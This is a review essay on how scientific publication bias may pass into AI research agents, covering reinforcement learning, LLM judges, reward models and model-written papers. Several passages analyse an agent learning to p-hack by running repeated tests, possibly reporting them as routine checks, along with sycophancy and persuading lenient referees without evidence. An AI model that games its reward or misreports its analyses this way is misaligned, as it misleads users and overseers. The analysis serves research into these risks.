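Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) acknowledge in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* that some of the original assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. They built a version of the model in which journals could publish null results, reviewers could catch errors, and laboratories needed grants. Publishing null results improved methods only when those results counted for nearly as much as positive ones. Peer review had to be almost perfect to make much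 difference, and it often reduced errors in published papers without improving the laboratories' methods. Changing how grants were awarded worked better. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false positive rates above 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60%, though this assumes that funders can tell which laboratories are careful.

The evidence that real science works like the simulation is indirect. Low statistical power over several decades fits the theory, but tight budgets or a poor understanding of statistics could also explain it. No large field looks like the simulation's end point, where 88% of published findings are false. About half of well-powered replications in the social sciences succeed, and the file drawer of unpublished results has shrunk in at least one programme of survey experiments. Smaldino and McElreath say that careers also depend on the quality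 and importance of a scientist's work. The simulation shows that honest people can produce worsening science if publication counts for enough, but it doesn't measure how much publication counts in practice.

### From laboratories to reinforcement learning

Smaldino and McElreath list three conditions for natural selection: methods must vary, the variation must affect success, and successful methods must be passed on. Reinforcement learning meets all three. An agent's attempts at a task vary because the model generates text partly at random. Some attempts earn more reward than others, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more common.

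Consider a simple case. An agent analyses datasets in which no effect exists, and it earns 1 for a significant result and 0 otherwise. In 99% of its attempts it runs one planned test, which succeeds 5% of the time. In the other 1% it runs up to 20 independent tests and stops at the first significant one, which succeeds 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64% of the time. Suppose that training makes each method more common in proportion to the reward it earns. If x is the share of attempts that use many tests, the share in the next round is

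0.64x / (0.64x + 0.05(1 − x)).

Each round multiplies the odds of the second method by 0.64/0.05, or about 12.8. Its share grows from 1% to about 11% after one round, 62% after two, and 95% after three.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the calculation uses only how often each method is rewarded. The agent might list every test in its report, or describe the extra ones as ordinary checks.

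This example is extreme in two ways. First, it includes no real effects, which would let an honest test earn the reward. If half of the datasets contain an effect that a single test detects 80% of the time, the planned test succeeds in 42.5% of attempts and the repeated tests in about 82%. The second method then takes 12 rounds to pass 95%. Second, developers are unlikely to reward significance directly. A more realistic worry is an LLM judge that slightly prefers positive reports. If no effects exist and the judge approves 60% of positive reports and 40% of null ones, the second method passes 95% in 30 rounds. The pressure disappears only when the judge approves both equally often, much as null results had to count for nearly as much as positive ones in the simulation by Smaldino and colleagues.

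Real training would not follow these numbers. Common algorithms change a model in small steps, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and they cannot reward a behaviour that the model never tries. However, a model can easily discover repeated testing, as the agents in the job-support trial did, although they had been asked for a compelling finding.

### Where the analogy breaks down

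The analogy applies to reinforcement learning but not to pretraining, which rewards only accurate prediction. A model gains as much from predicting the words "no significant effect" in a null paper as from predicting a positive result in another. If 94% of abstracts report a positive finding, pretraining pushes the model to report one 94% of the time, not more often, although a system that always chose the most likely wording could still raise that to 100%. Pretraining can pass on the results of selection among human scientists, as an expectation or a habit, without adding further selection.

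Developers also have more control over a model's rewards than anyone has over scientific careers. Changing how universities hire requires many institutions to act together, whereas a laboratory can change a model's reward before the next training run. This helps only if the developer notices the problem. A reward model trained on people's preferences may give higher scores to positive results even if nobody intended it to.

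A developer can also count the tests in an agent's log and penalize each one, whereas reviewers of human papers rarely know how many analyses the researchers tried. In the example where no effect exists, each extra test has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1, so a penalty of more than 0.05 per extra test would make further testing lower the agent's expected reward. Logs are less useful when an agent looks at the data, spots a promising subgroup and runs a single test on it.

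The effect of a reward depends heavily on what it measures. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts software, where programs must run and pass tests, with empirical science, where only experiments, controls and replications can show whether a claim is true. An agent trained mostly on software tasks would have few chances to be rewarded for a false scientific finding. It might still learn to exploit weak tests and carry that habit into data analysis, but we can't tell from the selection argument whether it would.

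*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends Smaldino and McElreath's argument to AI research and adds reviewers who also change their behaviour. Adding them brings the argument closer to how some agents are trained, because developers update reward models and LLM judges as well as the agents. A small preference for positive results among the judges could grow if the updates use reports that earlier judges approved, but it should shrink if they use reports that later experiments confirmed or refuted.

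Some agents don't behave as the selection argument predicts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed the code and raw model outputs from two agent-run projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents settled on a negative result too early. Two projects can't rule out a bias elsewhere, but they show that today's training doesn't always produce agents that favour positive findings.

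### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to quantify how much of science's bias AI systems inherit. It estimates the gap between the hypotheses presented as successful and those that hold up at 0.56 in psychology, 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

Chauhan then proposes an amplification index for a system that retrieves papers, generates a hypothesis or report from them, and has an automated evaluator score the result. For example, the system might find early studies claiming that self-control runs out with use, but miss the large replication that failed to confirm the effect. It could then propose a new intervention based on them, and the evaluator might reward the proposal for its novelty and citations. Each of the three stages has a multiplier for how much it increases the bias, and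 together the multipliers give an amplification of 2.18.

The multipliers are assumptions, and no experiment measured how much retrieval, generation or evaluation adds to the bias. Chauhan notes that the conclusion is unchanged under more conservative multipliers, but any multipliers above 1 will produce amplification. A stage could also reduce the bias, giving it a multiplier below 1, for instance if the system searched for failed replications or the evaluator penalised weak evidence.

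The index also appears in two forms, with values of 2.18 and 1.22. The smaller number is 2.18 multiplied by psychology's gap of 0.56. It cannot be a gap, because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. If 36% of psychology's hypotheses are true, the largest possible gap is 0.64, which a system would reach by presenting every hypothesis as successful. That is only 1.14 times the gap in the literature, so a system can hardly make psychology's record more one-sided by this measure, and an amplification of 2.18 is impossible.

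The gap is useful as a rough warning about the literature, but it is weak evidence of how AI systems behave. Chauhan calls the estimates approximate and leaves the experiments that would test them to future work. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write that early studies "have confirmed" that the gap makes current AI scientists favour positive findings. They cite only Chauhan's paper for this, and that paper did not confirm it. A reader who saw only the later paper could easily mistake an assumption for an experimental result.

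### When agents' papers become training data

Agents now write papers that other agents may learn from. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a team of agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. If developers pretrain the next model on such papers, it can learn any bias they contain.

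Retrieval can spread a bad method much sooner, because an agent can read another agent's paper as soon as it is online. *Science Utopia?* (2026), which simulates a research community of language models, describes an earlier system, AgentRxiv, in which agents build on one another's work.

Whether this loop makes the literature worse depends on how agents' papers compare with the papers they learned from. Suppose that human papers always overstate the success rate of hypotheses by 10 percentage points. Let m be the share of new papers that agents write, and k the overstatement in agents' papers divided by the overstatement in the literature they learned from. If the literature's current overstatement is B, the next generation's will be

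10(1 − m) + mkB,

and over time it will settle at 10(1 − m)/(1 − mk), as long as mk is below 1.

If agents copy the existing bias, k is 1 and the overstatement stays at 10 points however many papers they write. If they exaggerate the bias by a fifth, the overstatement rises to only 10.9 points when they write 30% of the papers, but to 50 points when they write 80%. If they instead halve the bias and write 30% of the papers, it falls to 8.2 points. The calculation is crude, partly because it assumes that agents' papers don't affect human authors, but it suggests that the loop becomes dangerous mainly when agents both exaggerate the bias and write most of the literature.

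The value of k depends on people as well as agents. Even if an agent reported every result accurately, the published papers would be biased if its users submitted only the positive reports. Because agents make studies easier to run, a researcher could run hundreds and leave nearly all of them unpublished.

Agents may also appear to confirm one another. Chauhan uses the term "replication laundering" for cases where one AI system repeats another's claim and later readers count the repetition as independent support. Tomašev and colleagues raise a related concern, that agents built on similar models will tend to pursue the same ideas. In the earlier example, a second study raised the share of true findings from 62% to 96% only because it was independent. If the second agent repeats the claim, or reanalyses the same data in the same way, the share stays at 62%, even though two papers now agree.

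## What models expect, propose and summarise

Most of the studies a model reads about in pretraining supported their hypotheses, so the model might come to expect that studies usually succeed. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the hypotheses models propose, their predictions of results, and their summaries of papers. The signs conflict, since models almost never propose that an expected effect is absent, but the newest ones predict effect sizes fairly accurately.

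### How often models propose a null

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023 in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They used the language model o3-mini to extract each preprint's hypotheses, research question and some factual background. They then gave the question and background to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the preprint had stated.

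They counted only substantive null hypotheses, such as the prediction that speaking two languages does not improve mental control once social background is taken into account. They excluded the formal hypothesis of "no difference between the groups" that researchers set up in a trial in order to reject it.

Authors proposed at least one null in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. Ministral 3B agreed with the authors most often, in 1.85% of all cases where they proposed one.

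Bao and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 of the preprints with longer inputs, and on 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint. The table shows how many nulls the authors and some of the models proposed per 10,000 cases.

| Source | Question and background | Introduction | Introduction and related work | 2026 journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 | 103 | 103 | 101 |
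| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 40 | 26 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 26 | 52 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| o3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More background did not systematically help. Deep Research proposed almost no null predictions, even though it could also search the web, where it might have found the earlier work that makes such predictions interesting.

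### Whether the gap is real

Bao and colleagues identified the nulls with a classifier trained on 2,000 examples written by o3-mini, half of them nulls. Two people checked 200 of the examples and agreed with every label. The classifier counts the words in each hypothesis, gives distinctive words more weight, and averages the probabilities from four standard statistical models. It correctly labelled about 99.5% of the examples held out from its training.

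The classifier's false alarms must be much rarer on these hypotheses than its 0.5% error rate suggests, which matters because nulls occur in only 0.8% of papers. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary hypothesis in 200, every model would appear to propose nulls at least 0.5% of the time, and all the models in the table are below that in nearly every test. The classifier could still be better at spotting authors' nulls than models' nulls, but that is unlikely to produce a gap of 103 to 6.

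The models might also have seen the authors' hypotheses, a problem known as leakage. That would make the models look more like the authors and so tend to hide a gap between them. Bao and colleagues discarded any background or question containing a sentence too similar to one of the hypotheses. To set the threshold, they had GPT-4.1 reword 1,000 hypotheses 20 times each and chose a value that caught 95% of the rewordings. They also left out arXiv, a large preprint site whose papers are common in training data. They searched a 10-billion-token sample of one training dataset for text from the preprints they did use, and found only four matching paragraphs, all false alarms.

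The wording of the questions could also discourage nulls, which would be a subtler kind of leakage. Two annotators read 300 of the questions, along with the background to each. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and the other put the figure at 82%. Most of the remaining questions asked how to achieve a goal, such as clearing the tumour cells that remain after chemotherapy, and so implied that something would work. There are too few of these questions to explain the whole gap between models and authors, since even Llama 3.1 8B proposed about two thirds fewer nulls than the authors did.

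The researchers also had information that no model could have, because they wrote their preprints after seeing the results. A researcher who finds no effect may present its absence as the original prediction. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell from an abstract whether a null result was predicted or only found. If some of the nulls counted as researchers' predictions were really findings, the true gap in predictions is smaller than it looks.

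The prompt is a bigger problem for interpreting the gap because it specified "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. Null results are hard to publish, so a model could avoid proposing them because it was following the instructions, even if it predicted that an effect was probably absent. Running the same test without the word "publishable" would show how much that word affects the gap.

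The gap could also arise without any false belief about science. If authors propose a null for one question in 100, and nothing in the question shows which one, a model that favours the most likely kind of answer will propose almost none. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest that rare forms of reasoning fade when a model compresses its training data. More varied output does not seem to fix this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as diverse as the authors' own, but they also rarely proposed nulls.

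### Pretraining or later training

The shortage of nulls could come from the pretraining data or from approval training. If approval training were the sole cause, base models, which have only been pretrained, should propose many more nulls than the finished versions.

Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their finished versions. The finished Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls than its base model and the finished Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but the finished OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. This inconsistency counts against approval training as the sole cause.

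That conclusion depends on OLMo. In the other two pairs, later training seems to have had a large effect. A 91% drop would take a model from the human rate of about 1% to about 0.1%, so in some models later training might explain nearly the whole gap. For OLMo, any shortage must come from pretraining or the prompt. Three small models can't show which pattern is more common in the large models that run research agents.

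The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of approval. Later training usually includes both training on example answers and rewards for preferred ones, and either could lower the null rate. Some developers release intermediate versions of their models, so researchers could measure the rate after each stage.

### The rise in abstracts without null statements

If researchers take their hypotheses from models, the shortage of nulls could spread to the literature. Bao and colleagues ran their classifier on the abstracts of about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no null statement. These shares had been falling, perhaps because of preregistration and other reforms, but they rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine, where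 more papers use or study AI.

The timing fits the idea that language models had an effect, but it is weak evidence that they did. The analysis does not identify which authors used a model, or what they used it for. The measure of AI use in each field counts papers in which AI is a method or a topic, so it includes work such as protein structure prediction and misses an author who privately asks ChatGPT for ideas. Other changes could also have reduced null statements. For example, researchers may have moved to topics with large datasets, where even small effects are statistically significant.

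The rise also came quickly. Medical studies published in 2023 often began years earlier, too early for their hypotheses to have come from ChatGPT. Models could have influenced these papers sooner by helping to write them. To test this, Bao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, and the rate of null statements stayed the same.

That result makes simple polishing an unlikely explanation, but authors also ask models for other kinds of help. A model told to shorten an abstract, or to make it more persuasive, might drop the null results first. Most arXiv papers are in computing, mathematics and related fields, where null statements may play a different role than they do in medicine. Better evidence would come from comparing papers whose authors disclose how they used AI with similar papers written without it.

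### Why simulated participants show larger effects

Researchers can learn what a model expects more directly by getting predictions from it, for instance by having it play the participants in an experiment. They describe a person to the model, show it the materials for one condition, and record its answer. They repeat this for many imaginary people and compare the conditions as they would in a real study.

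In 2025, Cui and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants in 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and overstated effect sizes.

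These look like the errors of a model that has learned to expect positive results. However, simulated answers often vary much less than people's, and that alone can produce the same errors, because a standardised effect is measured in standard deviations of the answers. Suppose a treatment raises answers by 0.2 points on a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 2. The standardised effect is 0.1, and with 100 people in each group the test statistic is

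0.1 × √(100/2) ≈ 0.7,

well below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the model predicts exactly the same 0.2-point difference but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standardised effect becomes 0.4 and the test statistic 2.8. A null result has become significant, although the model did not expect a larger change than people showed.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used language models to simulate 14 psychology studies. At low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, the answers hardly varied and the effects were too large. Higher temperatures produced more noise and fewer usable samples.

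Some simulations also get the raw differences wrong, so low variability isn't the whole explanation. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated a climate psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the LLMs' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for simple regression models. The errors included both underestimates and overestimates.

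One cause was that the models tied beliefs too closely to actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. A model that predicts persuaded people will act will misjudge many treatments, whatever it has learned about publication. Li and Ji used small, older models, so current ones may make this mistake less often.

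Results can differ greatly between models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested whether an AI fact-checker's label changed how accurate people thought political headlines were. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in 522 people's ratings. It explained 0.2% of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. Both models presumably learned from a literature with the same publication bias, so that bias is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

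Publication bias may still contribute. A model might recognise the experiment, infer what the researchers hoped to find, and answer accordingly. Researchers could separate this effect from that of low variability by comparing raw differences across topics. If publication bias is responsible, models should exaggerate raw differences most on topics where the published literature is most one-sided.

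### Forecasting the results of experiments

Simulations can be useful for ranking effects even when they get the sizes wrong. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) simulated participants in 70 preregistered US survey experiments. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The correlation would still be 0.85 if every prediction were doubled, so it doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right.

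A simpler test is to ask a model for the effect itself. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast specific effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access. For GPT-6 Astra, the test covered 862 effects from 21 papers.

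Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 0.021. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.040, and always predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. Astra's forecasts therefore distinguished larger effects from smaller ones.

Vivalt also fitted a line to the forecasts and results. A slope of 1 would mean that reported effects rose one for one with the forecasts. The slopes for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were between 0.86 and 0.90. If the line predicts results from forecasts, as is usual, the forecasts were roughly 11% to 16% too spread out. In the SCORE project's replications, the median effect was only 40% as large as in the original papers. If a model's forecasts were as inflated as the effects in the old literature,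 its slope would be closer to 0.4.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% of the time.

This is the best evidence against a strong learned expectation of success, but Vivalt could test forecasts only for studies whose results had appeared, and null results are less likely to appear. Papers may also have left out some of their results. Of the 14,103 forecasting questions drawn from the study plans, only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and 1,459 passed all the checks. Many questions will have dropped out for harmless reasons, such as unclear units, but some may concern outcomes that researchers measured and left out because they found no effect. A model could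 therefore predict reported results well and still be too optimistic about the full set of results that researchers obtain.

### Clinical trials and odds of success

Clinical trials could help close that gap, because registries list trials before anyone knows the outcome. Lee proposed testing how well models forecast whether trials will succeed. Nobody appears to have published that test, though two papers from November 2026 come close.

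*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) draws on 7,207 registered trials. The largest language model tested gave ranges that should have contained the result 90% of the time but did so only 70% of the time. For the smaller models, the figure was 58% to 63%. Hiding the treatment from the largest model lowered its figure only to 69%. These models were overconfident, but this doesn't show that they expected too much success, because ranges that are too narrow can miss in either direction.

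*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audits forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials will be completed. This too differs from Lee's test, because a trial can be completed and still find that the drug does not work. The audit also gives a reason for caution about method, since a model may have more information about a trial than the date of its final results suggests, for instance from press releases or conference talks.

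Outside research, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism directly. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone sitting an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success, s⁺, and the chance of failure, s⁻, both in per cent. Their score for each scenario is

s⁺ − (100 − s⁻).

The paper calls a positive score optimistic, and 14 of the 16 models had a positive average score. But the formula is equivalent to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, where s⁺ and s⁻ are a model's percentage estimates for success and failure, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change the score. A model that gave every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would score zero, however unrealistic that was. The paper's own example of a distorted judgement, 70% for success and 15% for failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimistic.

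The score measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. This tendency could still matter in research, where people usually ask whether an effect exists rather than whether it is absent. It disappeared when the scenario stated the true rate. Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their finished versions. Later training lowered the score in all five pairs from the Qwen family and raised it in all four from the Llama family, so a developer's choices after pretraining can strongly affect the odds a model gives.

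The forecasts and the missing null hypotheses are easier to reconcile if models leave out nulls from habit, or because the prompt asked for publishable ideas, rather than because of a mistaken expectation. However, the evidence comes from different models. Bao and colleagues' main panel included none from 2026, while most of Vivalt's were newer. Asking the same models to propose hypotheses and estimate the odds that each is true would test this explanation directly.

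### Overgeneralised summaries

A research agent can also distort the literature when it summarises it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that were broader than those in the originals. For example, "the drug reduced symptoms in the patients studied" might become "the drug reduces symptoms" in a summary.

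Most of the models broadened conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest model tested came out in early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

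A summary can broaden a conclusion without favouring a positive one, for example by turning "we found no significant improvement" into "the drug does not work". Models could have learned this mistake from scientists. Bao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Aczel and colleagues of 137 negative statements in psychology abstracts. Only 18% were correct statements that a result was not significant, while 23% were claims that the effect did not exist in the wider population.

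Either error removes information that a research agent needs. If a literature review states only that a programme "raises employment", the agent can't tell whether the evidence came from one small trial or twenty large ones, and it may plan its own study around an effect that is much smaller than it expects. To find out whether models favour positive results when they summarise, researchers could write pairs of abstracts that differ only in whether the study found an effect, and count how often the summaries overstate each abstract's conclusion.

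## What human reviewers, LLM judges and reward models favour

A model that forecasts results accurately could still favour positive findings if the people, reward models or LLM judges that approved its answers in training favoured them. The best evidence on whether approval depends on a study's result comes from experiments in which researchers showed human scientists the same study with different results.

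### The same study with a positive or a null result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. They invented a well-designed randomised trial and wrote it up twice, once with a positive main finding and once with no difference between the groups. Both versions contained deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the versions, and 210 returned a review. Among those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the null version.

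The result also changed how reviewers judged the rest of the paper. They gave the identical methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the null version. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version. An agent that checks its code only after a null result also scrutinizes null results more than positive ones.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, asked 480 economists at leading departments to assess short descriptions of studies. One study gave $8,000 to a randomly chosen half of 1,188 low-income students in Texas. Some economists read that the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, while others read that the increase was 1.1 points. Both estimates had a standard error of 2.9 points, so they were equally precise, but the 95% confidence interval excluded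 zero only in the positive version (0.9 to 12.3 points, compared with −4.6 to 6.8 in the null version).

Across all the descriptions, the economists thought a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points, from about 57% to 43%. They also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower on quality and 0.33 lower on importance. The penalty was about the same among PhD students and journal editors, though the sample included only about 35 editors.

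Chopra and colleagues found evidence against two reasons why some of this penalty might be justified. One is that a null result could be a sign of a hidden fault, such as poor measurement. The other is that journals might prefer surprising results because they change more minds. In a separate experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers mistakenly rated the null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the standard errors were the same. In the main experiment, some descriptions included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, which made a null result surprising, the economists gave it an even lower chance of publication, by another 6.3 points.

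Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and they were guessing what a journal would do rather than deciding what to publish. Other evidence on reviewers is weaker. In an experiment by Elson and colleagues (2020), conference reviewers also preferred positive results, but Discover Magazine points out that they had little to judge beyond abstracts of at most 300 words. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts submitted to medical journals. After adjustment for quality, the odds of publication were 30% higher for positive results (95% interval from 13% lower to 96% higher), so the true preference could be zero or quite large. The null results that authors chose to submit may also have been unusually strong.

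### How approval produces sycophancy

A preference like this could reach a model through the people who compare its answers. Reward models usually learn from such comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. If d is the difference between the scores of answers A and B, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>).

Suppose that people compare pairs of equally well-supported reports and choose the one with the positive finding 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score positive reports higher by d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards higher scores, while a penalty of strength β discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. The best trade-off between the two multiplies the odds of a positive report by

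e<sup>d/β</sup>.

With β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, which matches the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 58, so a model that used to write positive reports half the time would write them 98% of the time. A weak preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model, although training usually stops before this point and raters also reward accuracy.

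In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model to score well with a reward model sometimes made its answers less truthful.

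Sycophancy also affects LLM judges. *When AI reviews science* (2026) had an AI referee review papers, then answered its criticisms with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. The average rise was 0.53 points and was as large for rejected papers as for the best accepted ones. An agent trained against such a referee could learn to argue confidently instead of fixing its analysis.

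None of this shows that people who rate scientific answers prefer positive findings. Sharma and colleagues studied agreement with the user, who may be hoping for a null result. Participants in the experiments by Emerson and Chopra judged whether a study was fit for a journal. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement works may be just as happy with a clear "no" as with a clear "yes". To test this, researchers could show raters a positive and a null answer to the same question, both equally well supported by data. No such test seems to exist yet. If raters chose each answer about half the time, preference training would be an unlikely source of the bias, at least for questions where the user has no stake in the result.

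### Leniency among LLM judges

Many LLM judges are too generous. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They used the original submissions, before the authors had responded to any reviews. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the two open models gave 7.9. The open models also failed to separate the papers that the conference accepted from those it rejected:

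| Reviewer | Mean score, 21 accepted papers | Mean score, 29 rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |

Bao and colleagues found much the same for hypotheses. They asked thousands of scientists to rate machine-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and gave three LLM judges the same instructions and nine-point scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

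Some models are much more lenient reviewers than others. *All accept no reject* (2026) compared six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts, of which human reviewers had accepted about 67%. Most of the models accepted more than 98%, but o3 and GPT-5 were close to the human rate. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, the average ratings of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close to those of human experts.

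A lenient judge does not necessarily favour positive results. If it accepts 98% of all papers, it must also accept most of those with null results. Leniency can even disappear in training. A common reinforcement learning method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then converts each answer's reward r to

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a judge adds two points to every score, the mean also rises by two points, so each report's score relative to the mean stays the same. But a bonus given only to positive reports still gives them an advantage over the others.

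A judge's bonus for positive results can matter more when its scores are bunched together. Suppose the bonus is 0.3 points. If differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of one point, the bonus is about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores barely reflect quality and their standard deviation is only 0.3 points, the bonus is as large as a typical difference in quality. Even a small preference for positive results is therefore risky in a judge that can't distinguish good work from bad.

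### Higher scores for machine-written work

LLM judges have another bias, towards machine-written hypotheses, that could be mistaken for a preference for positive results. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the two judges that rated both the authors' hypotheses and the machine-written ones found the latter more novel. DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists had not rated their own hypotheses, so the study can't show how large the difference should have been.

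Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found a similar bias in reviews of full papers. They matched 100 human papers with machine-written papers on the same topics and had three recent models, including GPT-5.5, review them. The machine-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues then took the 15 pairs in which the models had most favoured the machine-written paper and asked people to compare them without knowing which paper was which. The people chose the human paper 57% of the time, chose the machine-written one 33% of the time, and called the rest ties.

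Style is a more likely explanation for the higher scores than more impressive results. The writing agent predicted its results instead of running experiments, and Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. When a model polished 40% of a human paper without changing its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a rise of 0.45 points after a model rewrote papers in this way.

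In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer scored a paper lower, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points, if it named an AI as its author. Models can understate novelty. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave models questions that nobody had yet answered. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

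### Changing only the result for an LLM judge

An experiment can measure a preference for positive results only if it holds a paper's style, author and quality constant. The closest evidence in *LLM-REVal* concerns papers about the limitations of AI models, such as audits for bias. Li and colleagues matched each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The LLM reviewers gave the papers about limitations scores that were 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than those of the matched papers.

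Li and colleagues suggest that training models to give positive responses may have caused this bias. But a paper about a limitation can still have a statistically positive result, such as finding that a model discriminates against some applicants. The bias may also be against a gloomy tone. Human papers with more negative words in the abstract had lower scores, but among the machine-written papers, which kept an upbeat tone throughout, those with more negative words had higher scores.

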